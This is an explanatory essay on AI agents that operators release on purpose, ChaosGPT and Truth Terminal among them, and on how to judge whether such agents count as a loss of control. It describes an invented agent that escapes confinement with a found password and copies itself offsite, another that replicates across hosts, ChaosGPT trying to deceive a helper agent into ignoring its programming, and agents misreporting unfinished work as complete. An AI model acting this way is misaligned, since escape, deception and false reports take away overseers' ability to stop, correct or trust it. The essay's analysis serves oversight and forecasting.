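# When people set AI agents loose on purpose: ChaosGPT, Truth Terminal and the meaning of loss of control

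## Released agents and the question they raise about control

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, use tools and act without a human prompt at each step. Its operator is whoever sets it up and runs it. Most operators give an agent a bounded task and check the results. Since 2023, however, some operators have deliberately given agents open-ended goals, along with social media accounts or money, and let them act in the world with little or no supervision. Such an agent is a released agent. An early example was ChaosGPT, whose operator told it in 2023 to destroy humanity. Truth Terminal, an agent with a cryptocurrency fortune, came later.

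People disagree about whether an AI agent that someone released on purpose is out of control. The disagreement is a practical problem for anyone who writes or judges forecasts about "loss of control" over AI, because each forecast must resolve as yes or no.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only continues text. It starts from the text in its context window and adds a fragment at a time until it produces a marker that ends its turn. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes how software turns this into action. The software fills the context window with instructions and earlier material. The model's output may then include a function call, which is a request in a set format to run a tool, such as one that searches the web, reads a file or posts a message. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from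 there. The cycle repeats until the job ends or something stops it. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions from readers and settled on one in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He didn't require that a user set the goal, since one model can now set the goal for another.

What an agent can do depends mostly on the code around the model. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes two early programs that ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, in a loop. Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, an investor and not a professional software developer, wrote BabyAGI. His first version did not execute the model's responses, but other developers soon wrote versions that acted on the internet.

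Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system an agent if a language model chooses its next step, and a workflow if programmers have fixed the steps in code. A bot that posts the weather every morning is a workflow, even if a language model writes the posts.

An agent that runs for weeks needs memory outside its context window, which holds only the work in progress. This memory is usually kept in files. According to *Memorix*, the software loads rule files in full before the loop starts, while ordinary files enter the context only when the agent opens them. An operator can therefore redirect an agent by editing a text file. Other systems search an outside store for fragments that resemble the current task. The agent also needs something to start it working. OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people run on their own computers, has a "heartbeat" that by default starts a new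 turn every 30 minutes, whether or not anyone has written to the agent.

Finally, an agent may depend on accounts with the company that sells access to its model, the firm that rents out its server, and the platforms it posts on. Each account is a control point, meaning something a human can use to stop, redirect or disable the agent. Every call that an Auto-GPT agent made to OpenAI's model cost its user money, as Kahn noted, so the agent would halt once nobody paid. Nathan Benaich, a venture investor whom Kahn quoted, thought that agents might in future run on free models as capable as GPT-4. They now can, since OpenClaw works with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone may download. An operator who runs such a model on a home computer removes the model company as a control point, but someone can still stop the agent by unplugging the computer.

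### Wallets, private keys and memecoins

Released agents that handle money tend to handle cryptocurrency, because software can send and receive it without a bank agreeing to open an account. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a crypto wallet stores keys rather than coins. The public key works like an email address, which other people use to send funds. The private key is a secret, randomly generated code that authorises spending. Nobody can change or replace it, and an owner who loses it loses the funds for good unless they have kept the seed phrase, a list of words that restores the wallet.

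When people report that an agent "has" a wallet, they may mean only that its software can sign payments with the private key. The operator may also hold a copy of the key or the seed phrase. So may a custodian, a firm that manages keys for its customers. Any of them could spend the money too. An operator cannot cancel the agent's copy of the key like a bank card. To cut off the agent's access, the operator has to move the funds to a new wallet before the agent spends them.

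A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token built on a joke or trend, with no underlying business. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* attributes the value of these tokens mainly to market demand and speculation, and notes that they carry no right to any business's income, profits or assets. Because the price depends largely on attention, an agent that does little besides post can end up with a large sum if traders take a liking to a token connected with it and the holdings in its wallet rise in value. It may not be possible to sell the whole holding at that price.

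### What a forecasting question has to settle

A forecasting question asks whether some event will happen by a stated date, and forecasters answer with probabilities. The later ruling on whether it happened is the question's resolution, and the written rules for making that ruling are the resolution criteria. On the forecasting website Metaculus, only administrators may resolve questions. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, writers should leave administrators little room for discretion by defining terms, thinking of borderline cases, and writing down how each would resolve.

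They have to do this in advance because by the time an odd case turns up, forecasters have already made their forecasts and each has a stake in one reading. Even words that are easier to define than "control" can cause trouble. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a dispute over what it means to "regularly sell" something and what counts as a "restaurant", which an arbiter had to settle.

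Metaculus recommends checking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively if the event in a question's criteria took place. It credits this test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that does poorly on the test, since it is unclear how to tell one type of AI goal from another. "Will humans lose control of an AI agent by 2030?" has the same problem. A clairvoyant could see every log, password and private key of a released agent and still be unable to answer, because the question doesn't define what counts as losing control.

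Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and tracing who holds the key to an anonymous operator's wallet could take weeks.

### Release and escape

In one invented case of a released agent, a hobbyist rents a server, installs agent software and gives the agent a social media account, a wallet with 500 dollars and the instruction to become famous and make the money grow. She switches off the setting that asks her to approve each action and goes back to her job. Over three months the agent posts several thousand times, insults a local politician and puts all 500 dollars into a memecoin. She learns of this from a newspaper, though she still has the password to the server.

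A freight company uses an agent to rebook late shipments. Its engineers have confined the agent to one server, blocked most of its internet access and required a clerk's approval for every payment. When the agent can't complete a booking, it finds a cloud-hosting password in an old file, starts a copy of itself on an outside machine and pays the carrier from there. The engineers notice and shut down their server, but the copy keeps booking shipments. The agent has escaped, meaning that it has got past limits someone was trying to keep in place.

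Some real incidents resemble the freight case, though most are less dramatic. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 13, the agents continued where they might have stopped, and in six the task was impossible within the agent's permitted scope. In 20 of the 22, weak restrictions in the environment let an out-of-scope action take effect. Bouke's criterion is action beyond an approved limit, which doesn't apply to the hobbyist's case because she approved everything beforehand.

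The difference between release and escape is whether a human had set a limit and meant it to hold, not how much harm the agent does. The hobbyist's released agent could wreck a reputation, while the freight company's escaped agent booked some lorries. A released agent can also escape. If the hobbyist had capped her agent's spending at 50 dollars a day and it had found a way round the cap, it would have escaped that limit while remaining as free as she had made it in every other respect.

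### Ability, exercise and intention

Whether the hobbyist's agent was out of control during those three months depends on what control means. The agent acted without human direction, so it was out of control if control means that a person is steering. But nobody tried to steer it and failed, and the hobbyist could have shut down the server on any evening, so it was not out of control if the power to step in is enough. Published sources do not settle which meaning to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems "outside of anyone's control", which seems to favour the second answer, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that loss of control could result from deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems.

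The disagreement persists because people use the same word, "control," for the ability to control an agent, the use of that ability, and the intention to use it.

*Ability* is whether some human could stop or redirect the agent if they tried. It depends on servers, passwords and keys, and people other than the operator may have it. For example, the firm that rents the hobbyist her server could cut her agent off without asking her. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) emphasizes ability, focusing more on what humans cannot do than on what AI systems can do.

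*Exercise* is whether a human does in fact direct or check the agent. It comes in degrees, and some of it happens ahead of time. Anthropic mentions that developers often set a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps, to maintain control. Someone who sets one has exercised control once, in advance, and need not be present when it takes effect. The hobbyist's single instruction also directed her agent, after a fashion. (The same Anthropic article describes the model as keeping control over how it accomplishes a task. An agent can choose all its own steps while a human decides whether it runs at all.)

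*Intention* is whether anyone means to direct or check the agent. Outsiders can only infer it from what the operator does and publishes. In an uneventful month, the hobbyist's behaviour would look the same whether she meant to step in only if something went badly wrong or to leave the agent alone whatever happened.

Small changes to her case show how these differ. If she begins reading the posts every night and rewriting the instructions, she exercises control, but her ability to do so has not changed. If she instead runs the agent on hardware nobody else can reach and destroys every password at the outset, she gives up that ability on purpose, and nobody has tried to step in and failed. Or suppose she accidentally loses the only password, and with it the ability to step in, but doesn't notice until a month later, when a post horrifies her and she tries to log in. A forecasting question with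 a deadline during that month would resolve differently depending on whether losing the ability is enough or someone must also have tried and failed.

### The order of work

The best way to judge whether a released agent counts as a loss of control is to establish first who can stop it, checking each control point in turn. This is a matter of evidence, and the later steps depend on it. The next step is to compare the findings with a particular definition of loss of control. This will settle many cases, because a definition under which nobody can regain control excludes every agent whose operator can still log in. Any remaining doubt will probably concern intent, and the person ruling has to decide whether giving control away on purpose counts as losing it. Someone writing a question can draft it once these points are settled, but someone resolving an existing question has less freedom because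 its criteria supply the definition. If the criteria don't mention intent, the resolver has to decide how to treat it and give reasons.

An operator's announcement that an agent is now free or autonomous is fair evidence of what the operator wants people to believe, but poor evidence of who has the password. People may be tempted to start from the announcement because, unlike the password, it is public.

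## How to establish who can still stop an agent

An operator who calls an agent autonomous may mean that it chooses its own next step, or that nobody can switch it off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines blockchains with AI, distinguishes these meanings. Intelligence autonomy is a system's capacity to act on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules written in advance. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually mean when they call a blockchain program autonomous. According to the survey, current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily any execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down the servers they run on.

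How much a system decides for itself doesn't determine whether anyone can stop it. A blockchain program that swaps one token for another by a fixed formula makes no real decisions, but it may run for years with no one able to stop it. An agent that plans a month of work by itself stops when someone closes its hosting account.

Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous, although promoters of "agentic wallets" often claim that it does because the agent can then earn, spend and survive alone. In their view, a wallet doesn't make the model more capable or the agent harder to shut down. It automates payments and trades so that a human doesn't have to approve each one, which conventional payment systems can also do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) similarly treats an agent's autonomy as dependent on how someone has configured the system, and does not infer it from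 the tools the agent can reach.

Money can still indirectly affect who can stop an agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that pay for their own operation. Once an agent's revenue covers its running costs, it no longer needs a human sponsor, so a sponsor can't stop it by refusing to pay. The hosting firm can still cut off a customer who pays on time. To assess an agent's execution autonomy, an investigator therefore has to check every control point.

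### The control points

The table below grades evidence as strong if an outsider can check it and the operator could not easily fake it. Evidence is moderate if it depends on trusting someone with no obvious reason to lie, or on a technical safeguard with known weaknesses. Evidence is weak if it would look much the same whether the claim was true or false.

| Control point | Who may hold it | Can the operator give it up for good? | Evidence and its strength |
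|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The company that serves the model, or a reseller; nobody, if the agent runs a downloaded model | Yes, by changing to a downloaded model | Model company's records: moderate. Operator's word: weak |
| Server | The operator, the hosting firm, whoever has the machine | The operator can give up the login, but whoever houses the machine can switch it off | A witnessed shutdown: strong. Hosting firm's records: moderate |
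| Code and instructions | Anyone who can edit the files; for a blockchain program, whoever has the right to upgrade it | Yes for a blockchain program; otherwise only by giving up access to the server | On-chain record of upgrade rights: strong. Hardware attestation: moderate at best |
| Account credentials | The operator, the agent's software, anyone with the recovery email or phone number | Yes, but the platform keeps its own power over the account | Platform's records: moderate. Operator's word: weak |
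| Wallet keys | The operator, the agent's software, a custodian | Yes, but a hidden copy may survive | On-chain records: strong on what a key did, weak on who has it |
| Approval of outputs | The operator or a helper | Only by losing the means to turn approval back on | Settings and logs: moderate if a third party keeps them. Posting times: weak |
| Outside parties | Platforms, exchanges, token issuers, courts | No, though the agent can stop depending on them | A past suspension, freeze or order: strong |

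It makes sense to begin with the server, because access to it often gives access to other control points. Anyone who can log in can usually read the passwords and private keys on the machine and edit the agent's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and found that instruction files written by humans set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Sealed hardware keeps administrators out of a running program, but Allen and colleagues warn that whoever runs the machine may still be able to interrupt the program and restore an earlier state, erasing whatever the agent had stored in memory since.

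An operator can permanently give up one way of controlling an agent and still keep others. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain, with a very small neural network in place of a language model. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly gave up the right to change the blockchain programs that govern the agent. The operator can still halt it, because each step needs a mathematical proof from the operator's computer and input data signed with a key the operator holds. The agent also needs Solana to keep running and its own account to stay above a minimum balance. Anyone can top up that account, so letting the balance run out will stop the agent only if nobody else adds money.

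A password is only one way into a social media account. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an experiment in which developers gave an agent sole charge of a Twitter account. Besides changing the password, they had to remove the phone number, replace the email address that could reset the password, disconnect other apps and log out every open session. They gave up the account for only seven days, after which the software was set to reveal the credentials to them.

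The first thing to find out about an agent's wallet is what kind it is. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that make payments, uses "wallet" for both company-managed accounts and wallets with a private key, and a company that manages an account can normally freeze it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that wallet software may also ask a human for consent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends building spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and emergency revocation into the wallet itself, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. If a wallet has emergency revocation, whoever holds that right can cut the agent off from its money without having the agent's key.

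Turning off approval gives up very little if the operator can turn it on again, as the hobbyist could.

Outside parties can usually restrict an agent more easily than they can shut it down. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a partly fictional design study of agents that outlive their owners, expect websites to delist such agents, data services to refuse them and issuers of stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency) to freeze their holdings. Stopping a program that runs on a blockchain is far harder. Halting The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a blockchain program, took a contested change to the whole Ethereum network in 2016. Courts can act only through people or firms, for example by ordering a host to close a server or an operator to hand over a key. Such an order has no effect if nobody within the court's reach has the server or the key.

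### What the evidence can prove

It is much easier to prove that somebody can stop an agent than to prove that nobody can. An operator who claims to have a login can change a line of the agent's instructions at an agreed time while a witness watches the result. There is no similar test for a claim to have thrown the login away. As Nous Research points out, people cannot forget passwords on purpose, and outsiders cannot verify a promise not to use them. An operator's admission of control therefore deserves more weight than a denial, especially if the admission exposes the operator to blame.

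An operator can rewrite the logs on their own server, so a hosting firm's access and billing records are better evidence. However, someone resolving a forecasting question will rarely get to see them.

On-chain records are public and very hard to alter. They show which key signed a payment, how much money remains and, in a case like Suzuki's, whether anyone can still change the program, but not who has a copy of the key. Hu and Fangting observe that nothing on the chain distinguishes a wallet whose owner has died from one whose owner is asleep. An operator who has not used a key for six months may have lost it or may have had no reason to use it.

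A hardware attestation is a statement of what software a processor is running, signed with a secret key inside that processor. It can show that an agent is running the code its operator published. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on this kind of hardware, explains that attestation cannot show who has physical custody of the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to servers and about $1,000 of equipment extracted signing keys and forged attestations that passed the standard checks. An attestation is fairly good evidence if the machine is known to be in a guarded data centre. It is much weaker if the machine may be in the operator's basement, since the operator then has both the access and the motive to forge it. It does not show in either case that nobody can unplug the machine.

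### An invented agent from launch to last control point

Marta, a retired programmer, launches an agent on 5 January 2026 that trades cryptocurrency on a decentralised exchange (a blockchain program with no company managing customer accounts) and posts about its trades. She rents a server for 30 dollars a month, pays a model company 60 dollars a month and puts 3,600 dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in the agent's wallet. The last column shows who could stop the agent without anyone else's help.

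| Date in 2026 | What happens | Monthly cost | Who could stop it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Launch; Marta approves every post and trade | $90, on Marta's card | Marta, hosting firm, model company |
| 2 February | Marta turns off approval | $90, on her card | Marta, hosting firm, model company |
| 2 March | She announces that the agent is "free" and deletes her copy of its social media password | $90, on her card | Marta, hosting firm, model company |
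| 1 April | She changes to a downloaded model on a larger server | $120, on her card | Marta, hosting firm |
| 4 May | She moves the software and a new wallet key into sealed hardware, keeping a digital certificate that can order the agent to stop | $120, on her card | Marta, hosting firm |
| 1 July | She starts copies with two more hosting firms, and each copy replaces any other that stops | $360, from the agent's wallet | Marta |
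| 20 July | The social media platform suspends the agent's account, but the trading continues | $360, from the wallet | Marta |
| 12 August | Marta's certificate expires | $360, from the wallet | Nobody |

The last control point lapsed on 12 August, more than five months after Marta's announcement. On 2 March she had given up only the password, which she could have reset by email, and she could still have shut down the server. When she turned off approval in February, she stopped using most of her control over the agent but kept the ability to use it. The platform could silence the agent from the start but could not stop it from trading, and after 20 July it had nothing left to withhold.

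Two things could change the August date. First, the three hosting firms could still stop the agent by closing all their servers on the same day, so if joint action counts, human control lasts until the agent stops. Leaving aside trading gains and losses, the 3,600 dollars pays for ten months from 1 July, so the agent will stop at the end of April 2027 unless someone tops up the wallet. Second, the August date depends on Marta's word. An outsider could check the wallet balance on the chain and perhaps obtain the hosting invoices, but could not confirm that she hadn't kept a second certificate.

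### Where these checks go wrong

Marta's agent might well have posted in March that its creator could no longer reach it. The post would have been false, and worthless as evidence even if true, because a language model can write such a sentence without any information about who has the passwords. Agents can be unreliable even about their own work. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. In several cases the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

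People also overlook a human who chooses or writes what the agent appears to publish, as happened with some viral posts on Moltbook and, in a milder form, with Truth Terminal, whose posts a person approved. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect such people from the timing of posts. Software on a schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person who intervenes will tend to make the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, so an agent posting exactly every four hours would score zero. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li counted the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest scored in between.

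Li's test is useful for describing a population of agents, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. A faulty server can make an autonomous agent's posts irregular, and a person who writes posts and schedules them every four hours would pass as autonomous. Li found no significant association between the timing scores and either the content of the posts or the characteristics of the accounts' owners. Better evidence came from outside the test. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. The platform then went offline for about 44 hours and made every agent log in again, which required the operators' help. Three quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous did not reappear while Li was watching.

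The company that provides the model is easy to forget because it never appears in the agent's posts. The developers of the Twitter experiment put the agent's accounts, memory and software loop in sealed hardware, but they relied on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to language models, to run the model faithfully. An agent that depends on such a service can lose access to its model even if its passwords are well protected.

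Providers are harder to trace when an agent uses several of them. MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software developer in February 2026, rotated between models from several companies. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer's own account, the operator said no single company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. If so, one company could have refused service without stopping the agent, and may not have known it had a reason to. The claim comes from an anonymous operator, so it is weak evidence until one of the companies confirms it.

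## The ChaosGPT experiment of 2023

ChaosGPT appeared on 5 April 2023, six days after Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT, the program it ran on. That day, an anonymous Auto-GPT user posted a video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity" on a YouTube channel named after the agent. The video lasts about 25 minutes and shows the agent's output as it works. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet trends, counted over 119,000 views in the first week.

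Auto-GPT starts from a name, a character and a list of goals. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT's character was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". IFLScience, a science news site, lists its five goals, which were to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and become immortal. Each goal came with a sentence of explanation. For example, the AI was to cause chaos because it takes pleasure in it, and to destroy humanity because it sees humans as a threat to its survival. The operator had therefore supplied motives as well as goals, and much of the menace in the agent's later output came from the model staying in character.

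### Continuous mode

Auto-GPT normally paused after each step. According to 2023 usage notes titled *Auto GPT*, the user could then approve the next command, approve a set number of commands in a row, type feedback to the model, or exit. In continuous mode, the program went on to the next step without pausing.

The program's own instructions warned against using continuous mode. *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes them as they stood in spring 2023. They called the mode "not recommended" and "potentially dangerous", and said it might cause the AI to run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise. They told users to stop it by pressing Ctrl + C, the usual keyboard command for ending a program.

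*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023), a paper that classifies agent software by how much it leaves to the model, concludes that continuous mode leaves users "with no further intervention capabilities". Users could indeed no longer steer the agent by rejecting commands or sending feedback, but they could still end the run at any moment and restart it with the pause for approval restored.

### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4

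Reports disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says it used GPT-3.5, while a participant in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, says it mostly used GPT-4. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause disasters, also implies GPT-4. IFLScience mentions GPT-4, but in a quotation from Auto-GPT's makers about their program in general, which is not evidence about this run.

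Auto-GPT could run on either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Significant Gravitas, the account that publishes the program, listed GPT-4 for generating text and GPT-3.5 for storing and summarising files. The usage notes also include an option to run on GPT-3.5 alone, and their example combines that option with continuous mode. The default settings would have used GPT-4, but ChaosGPT's operator had modified the program. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description mentions only OpenAI's official API, which lets other people's software send requests to the company's models.

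It remains uncertain which model ran ChaosGPT's main loop. The Decoder makes the most direct statement about it but gives no evidence. The helper agent that ChaosGPT later tried to recruit ran on GPT-3.5, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). The uncertainty matters if the case is used to measure what GPT-4 could do, but it doesn't affect who could stop the agent, because OpenAI served both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

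### One turn of the loop

At each step Auto-GPT prompted the model to reply in a fixed format. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), which tested the program on simulated tasks, reproduces a reply with fields for thoughts, reasoning, a plan, criticism and a command. The software carried out only the command, but the other fields could affect what happened by shaping that command or by remaining in the text the model received on later turns.

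The news site Futurism transcribed ChaosGPT's opening turn. Under "thoughts", the output stated a need to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. The "reasoning" was that this information would help it plan for chaos, destruction and dominance, and eventually immortality. The "plan" had three steps:

1. Search Google for "most destructive weapons".
2. Analyse the results and write an article about them.
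3. Work out how to include the weapons in its long-term planning.

The model wrote under "criticism" that it would need help from other GPT agents. The search then returned a news article, from which the model picked out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

The first two steps are easy enough to be a school assignment, and all the difficulty is in the third. Learning the name of a bomb brings an agent no closer to having one, but the criticism field, which was supposed to catch such errors, contained no mention of this. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* describes Auto-GPT as judging its intermediate results after every task and reordering its remaining tasks if necessary. However, the same kind of model wrote both the plan and the criticism.

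In one of the simulated tasks in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, an agent's self-criticism did little to help it. The agent, running on GPT-3.5, had to find a desk lamp in a room. It went to a shelf and nothing happened, while a second program that advised it kept suggesting the same shelf. The agent then planned to examine that shelf again, and its criticism was that it should have examined the shelf more thoroughly the first time.

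### What the agent did

ChaosGPT's next idea was to tweet about the bomb in order to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. The Decoder reports the chain of reasoning behind this. To get such a weapon the agent would first need more power, manipulating people was the best way to get power, and Twitter was a good place to manipulate them without breaking the law. (The instructions to destroy humanity had apparently left the model's respect for legal regulations intact.)

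The account posted its first tweets on 5 April. In one, it called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked, "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" In another, it described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said they had to be eliminated to save the planet. When Vice wrote about the experiment a day or so later, its only effect on the world had been these two tweets to 19 followers.

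The video also shows ChaosGPT trying to recruit help. Auto-GPT could start other agents and give them tasks, and ChaosGPT asked one to research deadly weapons. The agent replied that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT then made a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When this didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

On 9 April the Twitter account began trying to win over well-known internet personalities. IFLScience later reported that it had more than 7,000 followers. The growth came after the press had picked up the story, so it's poor evidence that the posts persuaded anybody.

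How the posts reached Twitter is unclear. Futurism lists the agent's tools as web browsing, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code. None of these is a tool for posting. The operator may have added one, the agent may have posted by running code, or the operator may have copied the text by hand. Vice and The Decoder write as though the agent posted the tweets, but neither explains how.

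### Why it got no further

The agent's plans called for things its tools could not reach. A browser can find a description of a nuclear weapon, but it cannot obtain one. Running code gave the agent more scope, and one participant in the *ChaosGPT* forum thread worried that it might break into a country's weapons systems. Another replied that important systems have passwords and that the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker. That seems right for 2023, and there is no report that ChaosGPT tried to break into any such system.

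Successful recruitment would have gained ChaosGPT little, since the helper was another language model, meant to do more research. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that the project bypassed the AI's safety filters, but the helper's filters held. If The Decoder is right about the model, both agents ran on GPT-3.5, which went along with destroying humanity when given a villain's character description but refused to research weapons when another agent asked without such a description.

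The propaganda failed because the account told people it wanted to eliminate them and, as a forum participant noticed, published its supposedly secret reasoning. IFLScience adds that it offered rewards to people who accepted its superiority. Another participant thought the agent was making all the classic villain's mistakes. They suggested this might be because so much has been written about film and cartoon villains, whereas real villains seldom set out to take over the entire world.

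### How the run ended

No reliable source records when or why the run stopped. Continuous mode was meant to keep the agent running until it had achieved its goals, but a 25-minute video can't show whether it did. The activity on 9 April could have come from the same run, a new one, or the operator typing. One person on the OpenAI forum, who built similar software but had no direct knowledge of this machine, asked how anyone knew that ChaosGPT was still running. They suspected that it was an ordinary copy of Auto-GPT on someone's laptop, with a memory that vanished when the laptop was off.

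Another participant in the thread mentions that Twitter had banned the account, without saying when or why. A ban would have ended the posting, but the program could still have continued searching.

### Who could have stopped it

The sequence of checks used for Marta's invented agent gives a simple answer here. The table combines 5 April and 9 April because there is no sign that control of any point passed from one party to another between those dates.

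| Control point | 5 and 9 April 2023 | After Twitter's ban | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Operator, OpenAI | The same, if the agent was still running | Video description names OpenAI's API: moderate |
| Computer | Operator, and a hosting firm if the operator rented it | The same | Nobody has identified the machine: weak |
| Code and goals | Operator | The same | Auto-GPT's design: moderate |
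| Twitter account | Operator, Twitter, perhaps the agent's software | Twitter | Forum remark about the ban: weak |
| Approval of each step | Operator, who had switched it off | The same | Video shows continuous mode: moderate |
| Wallet | None reported | None reported | Tool list contains none: moderate |

Either the operator or OpenAI could have stopped the agent on each of these dates without the other's help. The operator could have pressed Ctrl + C, switched off the computer or cancelled the key that gave the program access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have refused the key. Twitter could only have taken away the agent's audience. The weak evidence about the computer hardly affects this conclusion, because OpenAI could have cut the agent off wherever the program was running.

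A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same point about Auto-GPT agents in general. Even if such an agent broke into other computers, or got more API keys and started copies of itself, OpenAI could still shut it down by banning it. The agent would have to defeat OpenAI before it could do anything worse. The commenter said an agent built on a freely available model would have no such "stop button". OpenAI would have to notice the agent first, and there is no report that it took any action against ChaosGPT.

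The cost of running the agent was a further check on it. Significant Gravitas described Auto-GPT as expensive to run and advised users to limit their API spending. Such a limit would have stopped the agent even if nobody was watching, but it is not known whether ChaosGPT's operator set one. Significant Gravitas also disclaimed all responsibility for what the program did and placed it on the user.

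The operator could still control the agent but mostly stopped doing so after choosing its goals and mode. Because the operator also clearly intended to let it run, the case fits misuse better than loss of control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* implies the same by discussing it among the things malicious actors might do. This operator may not have been malicious, though. Several people on the OpenAI forum took it as a joke, and the video reads most naturally as a stunt.

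ChaosGPT is no evidence about whether AI systems develop dangerous goals by themselves, because its operator asked for harm in five numbered goals. Vice contrasts it with the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that wipes out humanity as a side effect of a harmless instruction to make paperclips. The ChaosGPT experiment tested how far a 2023 model could get with the goals it was given.

Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about whether this was a useful test. One thought it might do a lot to raise public concern by showing how easily anyone could make an AI *try* to destroy humanity, while the models were still too weak to succeed. Another replied that this underestimated how close the danger was. A third quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wanted such agents to go wrong early, while the damage would be relatively contained. The argument depends on people learning from the failures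 of weak agents before anyone runs stronger ones.

### The reassurance three years later

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Those limits were real in 2023, but they are much less reassuring in late 2026.

Hacking no longer belongs on the list, because agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It is no longer safe to assume, as the forum participant did, that they have no edge over an ordinary hacker. Agents don't always need skill either, since weak restrictions played a part in nearly all the incidents Bouke audited.

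Agents have also become better at planning. They now work on a single job for hours, and those that keep their memory in files, as OpenClaw's do, can pick up where they left off after someone switches off the laptop overnight. They are still unreliable in ways that could spoil a long plan. *Agents of Chaos*, for example, documented agents that reported work as finished when it wasn't.

An agent's chances of survival have changed mainly because of how its operator can get a model. If the operator runs a downloaded model, the commenter's stop button is gone from the start, and the agent doesn't have to defeat anyone. To spread, the agent still needs more computers, which it must either pay for or break into, so this limit also weakens as agents get better at hacking.

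Someone could repeat the experiment today on a laptop, with a downloaded model and the same five goals. Closing the laptop would still stop the agent unless it had already copied itself somewhere else, a possibility nobody had to consider in April 2023.

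## Truth Terminal and its memecoin fortune

Truth Terminal, a bot operated by the New Zealand designer Andy Ayrey, began posting on X (formerly Twitter) in June 2024. Unlike ChaosGPT, which had a violent goal and no money, it mostly told obscene jokes, and by late October its cryptocurrency wallet held tokens worth more than nine million dollars on paper. Commentators called it the first AI millionaire. How autonomous it was depends largely on how many of the steps between its text and its fortune involved Ayrey.

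### The Infinite Backrooms

In early 2024 Ayrey started having long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. According to a 2025 profile in the online magazine Pirate Wires, he would raise a subject the model was willing to discuss, such as consciousness, and push a little further each time until the replies became very strange. To free up his evenings, he then set two copies of the model talking to each other. He had primed one with ideas about self-awareness and prompted the other to act as a computer, which got it to drop its usual role as an assistant. The roughly 9,000 conversations went onto a website called Infinite Backrooms.

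Ayrey says that the models ended up discussing ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism in about a third of these conversations. In one, they invented a religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph that early internet shock sites made notorious. Ayrey saw that people would repeat the joke. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin*, he also wrote a paper on such machine-made religions, with an AI as co-author.

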